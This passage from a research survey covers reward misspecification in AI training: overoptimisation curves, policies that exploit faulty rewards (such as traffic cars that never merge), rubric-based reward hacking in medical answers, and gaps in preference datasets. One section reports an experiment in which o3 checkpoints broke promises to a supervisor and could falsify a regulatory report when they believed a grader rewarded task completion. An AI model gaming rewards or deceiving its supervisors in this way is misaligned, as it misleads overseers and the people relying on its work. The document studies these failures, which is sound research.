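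Pan and colleagues list the underweighting of smooth movement in Riverraid as harmless, but their plot for the same faulty reward shows the true reward rising and then falling as training continues. This is probably because the list compares policies of different sizes, while the plot varies the number of training steps. The appendix covers model size and the correlation between the two rewards but not training steps, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy. The paper also describes the true reward inconsistently, once as scoring points and moving smoothly, and once as staying alive and moving smoothly. Counting the training-steps result as harmful would raise the number of harmful rewards to six, and the number of harmful underweightings to two out of four.

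The diabetes omission caused harm without a sudden drop. Larger policies reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger policies used more than that per visit avoided, so their treatment cost more overall. If insulin cost a quarter as much, the break-even point would be about 16,900 units, and the same behaviour might save money. A patient who can easily afford insulin might prefer the larger policies at either price.

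With the epidemic omission, the true reward dropped abruptly as policies grew. It fell only slightly when Pan and colleagues instead increased capability by giving the policy better information, through random testing of more of the population. Larger policies imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues expect the public to resent restrictions without clear signs of infection.

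### Cars that stop merging

The clearest sudden drop occurs in a traffic task in which cars join a main road from a ramp. The true reward favours short commutes, but the faulty one measures average speed. Smaller policies merged their cars and slowed the other traffic a little, while larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

Some invented numbers show why this earns a higher reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the main road and one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to travel. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 average 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 average 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds, while the stopped car takes ten minutes, including the wait. Average speed during the wait is 23.8 metres per second instead of 20, but the average commute rises from 50 to 67 seconds.

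The reward may also explain why the change was abrupt. A car that merges very slowly holds up everyone behind it, so merging slowly could earn less than either merging quickly or stopping completely. A policy would then gain nothing by slowing down unless it stopped completely.

In most of the tasks, the faulty reward and the true reward were positively correlated even for policies that exploited the difference between them. Pan and colleagues calculated each correlation from 30 runs of a single policy, so it mostly reflects how both rewards vary with circumstances and gives little information about strategies the policy never tries.

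### Overoptimisation curves

Reward overoptimisation is the pattern described earlier, in which true quality declines while the proxy reward keeps rising. Lambert's examples include answers that are confident and wordy but no more helpful, and rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation without paying for thousands of human judgements. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.

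With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, for example on its size. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the gain as a share of the peak gain works out to x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. At 2.25 times the KL of the peak, x is 1.5, and the policy still has 75% of the peak gain with best-of-n and 89% with reinforcement learning. The gain falls to zero at 4 times the peak KL with best-of-n and at 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. Both curves decline gradually, so a developer who measures true quality regularly has time to notice the drop.

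Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. KL is therefore a poor way to compare optimisation pressure across training methods, and an omission may do more or less harm under one method than under another at the same KL.

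Policy size made little difference. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This seems to conflict with the results of Pan and colleagues, but only two sizes were compared, and the two studies used different kinds of policies. A small traffic controller may be unable to represent the strategy of stopping on the ramp, whereas both GPT-3 policies could presumably already write the kinds of text that the proxy overrated.

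These curves measure mistakes in learning a reward rather than omissions, because the proxies learned from labels that reflected everything the gold model scored. Those mistakes can't all be independent, normally distributed noise. If they were, true quality would have kept rising, as in the light-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues analysed.

Gao and colleagues found something like a threshold in the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and above that all of them improved. A dimension with its own reward model but very few labels might therefore be missing in practice. The 2,000 figure comes from one set-up with 2022 models. Larger proxies didn't need much less data than small ones to cross the threshold, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may be an artefact because it contradicts other results of theirs.

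Later work has mostly extended these findings. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on preferences without a separate reward model, also get worse at high KL. Retraining the reward model between rounds slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still explains overoptimisation using a schematic curve based on the 2022 study. Verma's search agent is a recent example of the same pattern. Rubric rewards can also be overoptimised.

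### When the reward has several parts

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One component of the reward measured how closely the line matched a reference in wording, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. A separate evaluation score combined three measures of similarity to the reference with three measures of variety.

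When they trained on either component alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the component's value at the peak its proxy point. They fitted a surface to the results from both sets of runs to estimate which pair of values gives the best text. That pair differed from the two proxy points, and they attribute the difference to correlation between the components.

When rewards are correlated, the point at which raising one starts to lower quality depends on which others the policy is raising at the same time. Adding or removing a dimension can therefore move that point. Suppose two rewards both rise with elaborate wording, and quality is s − s²/20, where s is their sum. Quality peaks at s = 10. If the second reward stays at zero, the first can rise to 10 before quality falls. If each point on the first also adds half a point to the second, s reaches 10 when the first is only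 about 6.7.

To use these limits, Moskovitz and colleagues let the weights change during training so that each reward reached its target and stayed there. In their best method, a weight can become negative once a reward overshoots. Targets 10% higher or lower than the estimated pair gave worse text, and so did the two proxy points found separately. When they trained three times as long as planned, the changing weights worked better than fixed weights tuned for the original length. Weights chosen in a sweep at one training length may therefore be wrong for a longer run.

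The evidence has two main weaknesses. The experimenters deliberately chose an evaluation score that would peak and then fall for both rewards, so the peaks aren't a finding. They also didn't vary the correlation, so attributing the difference between the joint and separate estimates to it is an interpretation. The estimates may also be noisy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the idea to a reward model based on a large language model, repeated the search several times, and kept the most cautious resulting point.

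### Later checkpoints side with the grader

More training can also change what a policy responds to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

They fine-tuned copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool during a coding task, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise and gives the gap between the two copies in percentage points and in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

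| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested four checkpoints on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, using 14 sets of tasks. The grader's supposed preference had more influence on the model's choices as training progressed. When the documents instead described conflicts between users, leadership and an invented EU law, the gaps changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

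This suggests that if the reward omits a value, good behaviour early in training may not last. A model that keeps its promises partly because it expects a reward has less reason to keep them once it learns that only finishing the task is rewarded. But when the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early one did. Including a value in the reward may therefore matter more as training goes on.

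However, the experiment changed what the model believed about the grader rather than removing a reward for honesty. In the harmful condition, the supposed grader favoured task completion over honesty. A grader that simply omitted honesty would neither reward nor penalise it, which could have a weaker effect. The results also don't show that the training run made the model dishonest. Before seeing any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time, but the early checkpoint's rate was also well above 40%.

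The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the rise was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Results also differ between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

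### Telling a real threshold from an artefact

A pass/fail score can make a steady change look sudden. Suppose a model writes reports of 100 statements, and a report fails if more than ten statements are false. At each checkpoint, the share of false statements rises by four percentage points. If errors are independent, the results are:

| Checkpoint | False statements | Failed reports |
|---|---|---|
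| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% |
| 3 | 10% | 42% |
| 4 | 14% | 84% |
| 5 | 18% | 98% |

The 10% threshold is in the scoring rule, not the model. The simplest check is to plot the share of false statements as well as the share of failed reports. Having too few checkpoints makes the change look even more sudden. An experimenter who saved only the second and fourth would see the share of failed reports rise from 4% to 84% with no measurement in between.

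Percentages can mislead even without a pass mark, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Højmark and colleagues use log-odds for this reason. A rise from 1% to 10% is about the same change in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 92%, though the second looks much larger on a chart of percentages. In the earlier example of the honest and the flattering answer, the log-odds of flattery rise steadily with training.

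A single training run can jump because of an unlucky batch or an unstable update, so a threshold is more convincing if several seeds show it at about the same point. But the runs should be examined separately before they are averaged, because an average can make abrupt changes look gradual. If five policies each switch from always honest to always dishonest, one at step 100, the next at step 200 and so on to step 500, their average honesty falls by 20 points every hundred steps. Moskovitz and colleagues show a run in which the rewards and their weights swing widely during training, and they note that averaging can hide such swings.

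Averaging over a mixture of prompts can hide a sudden change in a model or create a false one. If honesty falls from 95% to 5% on medical questions, and these make up 5% of the test, the overall score falls by only 4.5 points. Now suppose a model is honest on 95% of easy prompts and 55% of hard ones at every checkpoint. Raising the share of hard prompts from 10% to 50% between checkpoints still lowers its average from 91% to 75%. Scoring each kind of prompt separately, on the same prompts every time, avoids both problems.

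By these standards, the sudden drop in the merging task is probably real, because the true reward was a continuous measure and the larger policies behaved visibly differently. Exactly where the drop occurs is much less certain. Pan and colleagues identified the transitions from plots of individual policies and report no statistical test for them. The set of policies they later assembled for testing anomaly detectors can't be used to locate the drop, because they left out any whose true reward was neither clearly acceptable nor clearly problematic. A better check would be to train several policies at each of many sizes around the drop and see whether every one either merges normally or stops completely.

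## Incomplete rubrics as a test of omission

A rubric is the easiest kind of reward to check for gaps, because its criteria are plain sentences that people can sort and count. Researchers can also do the reverse of leave-one-out training by adding a criterion for a missing quality, training again and checking whether the quality recovers.

### A judge that errs and a rubric that leaves things out

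Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, did the most detailed study of such gaps, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marked as met.

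In each domain, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, checked the results. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of the criteria in each domain.

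This design distinguishes judge errors from rubric omissions. If the training judge marks a criterion as met and the panel, reading the same rubric, disagrees, the judge has misapplied the rubric. If the panel prefers one answer with the rubric and a different one without it, the rubric is probably missing something.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the first fault every 25 steps by calculating the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. A typical mistake was to credit an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. Some rejections may be the panel's mistakes, since the strong judge matched human experts' labels about as well as the panel members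 did.

The clearest evidence for the second fault comes from the medical run with the strong judge. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of 500 prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Such a reversal can also serve as a warning sign during development. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model got worse.

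| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

However, the panel's instructions favoured certain qualities even when it judged without the rubric. They listed the first five qualities in the table and required the panel to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. The size of the reversal therefore depends partly on how strongly those instructions favour the qualities that the rubric neglects.

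### Criteria for what to include and what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts into presence and absence criteria. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Absence criteria require it to be free of something, such as errors or invented details. Presence criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria for 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

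| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: facts and topics | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Presence: safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Presence: style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Absence: no factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence: other things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

These rubrics therefore underweight factual correctness rather than omit it. The factual correctness criteria also seem to be poor measures, because answers met them slightly more often after training even though the panel rated the answers as less accurate.

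A policy can meet more presence criteria by writing more, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). Much of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from answers making more claims, rather than from a larger share of those claims being false.

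This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't retrain with a different mix of criteria, and they ran each configuration only once. They found smaller declines on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose physician-written rubrics give absence criteria 22.5% of the weight. They suggest that this better balance explains the smaller declines. But they tested the same trained policy on both sets of prompts, so HealthBench's rubrics can't have influenced its answers. A more likely reason is that its answers to the HealthBench prompts were shorter.

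### Adding what was missing

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, ran the missing experiment by training the same base model on the same medical prompts with a different judge. The same decline occurred, but it was more severe. Average answer length rose from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. One answer about allergies and coughing ended with "Stay well!" and then started again, more than once.

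They then tried four repairs:

- adding two universal criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct;
- having a language model raise the weights of the absence criteria;
- adding new criteria throughout training with OnlineRubrics, a method that Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*;
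- adding a precision objective, which rewards the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

To decide which sentences are necessary, the judge first matches sentences to criteria. Each criterion has one point of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so repetition earns each sentence less. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer. The reward combines precision P with rubric coverage C, the weighted share of criteria met:

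reward = (1 + β²)PC / (β²P + C)

With β = 1, an answer with 80% coverage and 20% precision scores 0.32, while one with 60% of each scores 0.60. A larger β gives coverage more weight.

GPT-5.4 rated the results without a rubric. The win rate below is the share of prompts on which GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

| Reward | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness | Relevance | Win rate |
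|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.83 | 4.90 | 5.58 | 5.95 | – |
| Original rubric | 5.34 | 3.77 | 1.14 | 4.05 | 3.1% |
| Universal criteria added | 5.64 | 3.76 | 1.85 | 4.57 | 4.3% |
| OnlineRubrics | 5.68 | 4.05 | 1.79 | 4.49 | 10.6% |
| Precision objective (β = 1) | 5.73 | 4.81 | 4.49 | 5.87 | 68.0% |

The universal criteria recovered about a quarter of the lost relevance and a sixth of the lost conciseness, but no correctness. OnlineRubrics recovered a quarter of the lost correctness and similar shares of the other two. Raising the weights on absence criteria increased the win rate to 8.5%, but precision fell from 25.5% to 24.2% and answers stayed about as long. Reweighting can't help on prompts whose rubrics have no suitable criterion.

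The precision objective recovered 92% of the lost correctness, 96% of the lost relevance and 75% of the lost conciseness. Safety ended above its starting level, though the reward didn't include it. Coverage fell from 35.7% to 32.5%. Setting β to 1.25 prevented this fall on the medical prompts, but precision was 49.0% instead of 53.2%. In the science experiment, the same setting lowered coverage from 64.4% to 58.9% on ResearchQA, a separate set of research questions. Checking every sentence also increases the compute needed for each reward.

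The universal criteria and the precision objective name the same two values, so naming a missing value isn't enough. Ryu and colleagues also tried a simpler precision objective, in which the judge decides directly whether each sentence is necessary and correct. Its win rate was 44.0%, compared with 4.3% for the universal criteria.

One likely reason is that a single pass/fail criterion gives no credit for partial improvement. If each of 50 sentences has an independent 90% chance of being correct, the whole answer is free of errors only 0.5% of the time. GRPO compared answers in groups of 16, so about 92% of groups would contain no answer that met the criterion, and the criterion would provide no training signal in those groups. Another possible reason is that the precision objective gives the two values far more influence on the reward. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

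These results are the best evidence so far that missing or weak penalties caused much of the decline. But Ryu and colleagues used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions for GPT-5.4, which emphasise the same qualities that the precision objective rewards. With different instructions, one variant's win rate rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. They didn't test the original rubric this way, so its win rate of 3.1% might also be much higher with other instructions.

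### Making criteria hold together

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training Qwen3-4B on a sum of medical criteria raised coverage on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper measures appropriateness with physicians' criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. It argues that much of the harm comes from adding up the criteria, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important one by meeting several easy ones.

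The proposed fix, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating the problem and deciding what to do next. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets all the criteria in that group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels this credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

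Grouping criteria changes which improvements raise the expected reward most. Suppose a group of four equally weighted criteria earns credit only when the policy meets all four, and the policy meets each one independently. If it meets three of them 90% of the time each, improving on the fourth raises the expected reward 2.9 times as much as it would under a sum. If it meets those three only 20% of the time each, the same improvement raises it 3% as much as under a sum.

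| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness without losing coverage. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points. The failure clauses, which add prohibitions missing from the rubric, contributed only 2.3 points, about the size of the uncertainty in the results. Shorter answers alone barely helped.

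In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so rewriting the criteria mattered more. ProRubric's medical answers were still much less appropriate than the untrained model's and more than three times as long. ProRubric also scored 1.8 points lower than the sum on ResearchQA, where breadth is an advantage.

The two explanations are compatible. A missing criterion leaves a quality unprotected, and the way the remaining criteria are combined determines how strongly training works against that quality. An experiment on the untrained model's answers shows the incentive directly. When the criteria were summed, mentioning an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the same criteria were grouped, mentioning the extra item lowered the reward by 0.3.

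Other developers apply the same principle more simply. Verma's search agent earned auxiliary points only if its answer was at least partly correct, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion.

The reversal is less certain outside medicine. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had judges compare models in science without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and another in 90%. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model.

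### Revising the rubric during training

OnlineRubrics looks for missing criteria during training, so nobody has to know them in advance. At each training step, it pairs eight of the current policy's answers to a prompt with eight from an earlier version of the model. Another language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to human-written rubrics that averaged 10 or 18. Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to 8% over fixed rubrics on tests of general helpfulness and expert knowledge, but the method requires extra answers and comparisons at every step.

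The paper also proves that the error in the training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Halving the missing weight therefore halves this bound. The bound can't rank individual omissions by harm, because it doesn't account for how well the remaining criteria make up for each missing one.

In Ryu and colleagues' experiment, OnlineRubrics had the highest coverage of any method (38.7%), but the policy met 36.9% of absence criteria, about the same as with the original rubric. Answers still averaged 8,736 characters. Perhaps the model that writes the new criteria mostly finds more things for answers to include. Its instructions require a positive weight for every new criterion, although such a criterion can still require an answer to avoid something.

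*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) mainly addresses the judge's mistakes. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers, deleted the content that a criterion required, and found that GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time. Their method therefore also checks whether the required content is present and supported. After each stage of training, it raises the weights on types of criteria that the policy often fails and rewrites unclear criteria. A rewrite must keep the original requirement, so it can clarify an existing value but can't add a missing one.

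The improvement was in accuracy. On the hardest HealthBench prompts, Qwen3-4B's accuracy score rose from 10.6 with ordinary training to 13.0, and two other models gained 2.6 and 3.2 points. With the rubric's wording and weights frozen, Qwen3-4B's score fell to about 9.9, lower than with ordinary training. Training on the final rubric from the start gave 9.0. This suggests that the best emphasis depends on the policy's current mistakes, which fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's case for updating an incomplete reward.

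But each result comes from a single run, and another training algorithm reached 13.3 on the same test with the rubric unchanged. MetaRubric's reward also includes a multiplier for relevance, coherence and concision, the kind of term the Scale AI rubrics lacked. Fan and Yoon kept it in every version they compared, so its contribution is unknown. The method also needs extra judging and a second version of each prompt with one fact changed.

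### A few broad criteria or many narrow ones

A broad criterion covers cases nobody thought to list, but a narrow one gives the policy a more precise signal about what to change. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues for judging criteria one at a time. If a judge instead gives one verdict on K equally important criteria, the information about each shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K², which is a factor of about 676 for a 26-item rubric.

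Yet in the ProRubric experiments, one overall score for the whole list worked much better than a sum of separate verdicts. An overall score carries less information about each criterion, but it lets the judge keep several minor successes from offsetting a crucial failure. The score has to allow partial credit, though. When all the criteria were combined into a single pass/fail verdict, coverage fell to 33.5. In about two-thirds of the groups of sampled answers, every answer received the same reward, which gave the policy nothing to learn from.

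*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the size of the rubric, from 5–8 requirements in the smallest to 40–50 in the largest.

| Test | Smallest rubrics | Largest rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA (research questions) | 70.2 | 71.9 |
| DRBench (research reports) | 39.2 | 41.6 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 57.0 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 77.5 | 73.3 |

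Large rubrics did slightly better on tasks that reward breadth, and small ones did better on questions with a single correct answer. These differences may partly be noise, since the pattern isn't smooth. Rubrics with 15–25 requirements scored only 62.2 on ResearchQA.

The right size for a criterion also depends on the judge. Shan and Shao cite evidence that smaller judge models need more precise criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns against splitting criteria as far as possible and recommends stopping at the smallest meaningful unit. Ryu and colleagues' precision objective combines both approaches by applying two broad values to one sentence at a time.

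Adding criteria indiscriminately can weaken the important ones. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test each proposed criterion by writing the best answer they can that violates it, then editing that answer to comply. They keep the criterion only if the edit improves the answer and if a second answer, written to comply, gets worse when edited to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B had a win rate of 38.5% on a length-adjusted test of helpfulness when trained on the resulting rubrics, compared with 31.9% when trained on rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The gain was less than two points for Qwen3-4B.

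Leaving criteria out temporarily can help. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly removed about half of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Late in training, a stronger judge scored Qwen3-8B trained this way at 57.4% on ResearchQA, compared with 50.4% when it was trained on the full rubric. The gain on medical questions was only two points. Each criterion still counts about half the time, so a policy that neglects it keeps losing reward, which doesn't happen with a value that is never in the rubric. Overlapping criteria weaken the effect of random removal, as they do in leave-one-out training.

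## What preference data and reward models contain

Unlike a rubric, a reward model trained on people's choices has no list of criteria to check, so researchers have to infer what it leaves out from the ratings in its training data, the choices people made and the scores it gives.

### Which qualities the main datasets label

Many open reward models learn from a few public datasets, including three from NVIDIA. For the first, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. Correctness means including all the relevant facts without errors, coherence means clear and consistent expression, complexity means the expertise needed to write the answer, and verbosity means the amount of detail. The researchers describe this list of attributes as not exhaustive.

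*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) kept the same five attributes but had at least three people rate each of 21,362 answers from stronger models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) replaced the separate ratings with comparisons. Annotators compare two answers on a scale from −3 to 3 and justify their choice in 10 to 50 words. These justifications can show what annotators had in mind, but they are too short to cover more than the main points, so a value can affect a choice without being mentioned.

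The table adds two other widely used datasets.

| Dataset | What it labels | Separate honesty rating | Separate autonomy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | No | No |
| HelpSteer2 | The same five | No | No |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Overall preference, with written reasons | No | No |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness, overall score | Yes | No |
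| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm from 0 to 3, preferred answer | No | No |

None of the five datasets rates respect for the user's autonomy. Only UltraFeedback rates honesty, and its ratings come from GPT-4, not people. Correctness ratings are a poor substitute for honesty ratings, since a lucky guess stated with full confidence is correct but not honest.

A reward model can learn something about a value that its training data doesn't label. RewardBench is a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 did so on 92.8% of the safety questions, although safety isn't one of the five attributes that HelpSteer2 labels. The same base model trained on HelpSteer, which labels the same five attributes, did so on 56.8%. The prompts may explain part of the difference. HelpSteer's were business tasks such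 as summarising a document, while most of HelpSteer2's came from real conversations with ChatGPT.

Filtering can also remove a value from the data. Both newer NVIDIA datasets exclude examples on which the annotators still disagree by more than two points. This removed about 10% of the HelpSteer2 answers. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues treat such disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that someone missed something important. But people may also disagree because they hold different values, for example about whether an assistant should help with a risky personal choice. Excluding examples of that kind would leave less evidence about autonomy.

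### When the labels move together

In the two datasets with separate ratings, the other attributes differ greatly in how closely they follow helpfulness.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Squaring the correlation between two ratings gives the share of the variation in one that the other can predict. In HelpSteer2, correctness predicts 89% of the variation in helpfulness, so a reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings would still learn to favour correct answers most of the time.

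The original HelpSteer data show how correlation between attributes can make one look unnecessary. Correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together predict 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness, and correctness alone predicts 72.7%. The other three therefore add only 0.3 percentage points, even though coherence has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. Incoherent answers in this dataset were usually also incorrect, so the correctness rating already accounted for most of the difference, and the small gain doesn't mean that people tolerate incoherence. The remaining 27% could be noise or reflect qualities that nobody rated, and the regression can't distinguish the two.

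Coherence became a weaker predictor in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better models, whose answers averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence. A quality that nearly every answer has can't explain why people prefer one answer to another, even if they would care a lot about losing it.

### What sways people's choices

In an early audit, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of people to score 900 outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and a different group to mark whether each output contained any of ten types of error. They then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller effects, and four types of error got no weight.

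Those four were also the rarest, each occurring in less than 1% of outputs. The regression method, called Lasso, sets weak effects to exactly zero. In its standard form, with the setting that Hosking and colleagues used and errors that occur independently, an error found in a share p of outputs gets zero weight unless it lowers the score by more than

0.01 / (p(1 − p))

points. For an error in 20% of outputs, the threshold is 0.06 points. For one in 0.5% of outputs, it is 2 points on a scale that runs from 1 to 5. The method can therefore give no weight to a rare error that people consider serious. Hosking and colleagues themselves expect harmful content to matter in general, but their tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, which seldom invite it.

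They also found problems with the error labels. As a check, they included answers written for a different prompt. These were off topic but no less factual, yet annotators marked them as containing more factual errors, apparently because a poor overall impression influenced the specific judgement. The same effect could inflate the correlations in HelpSteer2 if annotators formed a general impression of an answer before rating its five attributes.

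In a second experiment, hidden instructions made models write more or less assertively. Ordinary annotators missed more factual errors in the assertive answers, judged against careful checks by Hosking and colleagues. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality (0.68). A reward model trained on such factuality labels would have a term for factuality, but that term would partly reward a confident tone.

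*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) audited a reward model's scores instead of people's. The model had 435 million parameters and was trained partly on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 161,000 pairs of answers compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were target features, which the data was meant to teach. The other 17 were spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a model might learn by accident.

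A regression on these features estimated how many points each added to the reward. Training on HH-RLHF raised the figure for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, so eloquence was still worth more than a third as much as harmlessness. In 26% of pairs, the trained model also scored the answer people had rejected above the one they chose. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training. Revel and colleagues partly blame noisy human labels, though the two AI models could also be making the same mistakes.

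How the list is divided also affects the findings. Breaching privacy counts as a spoiler feature because it isn't one of the two targets, but the reward model learned to penalise it, as most people would want. A value outside the 19 features can't appear in the results.

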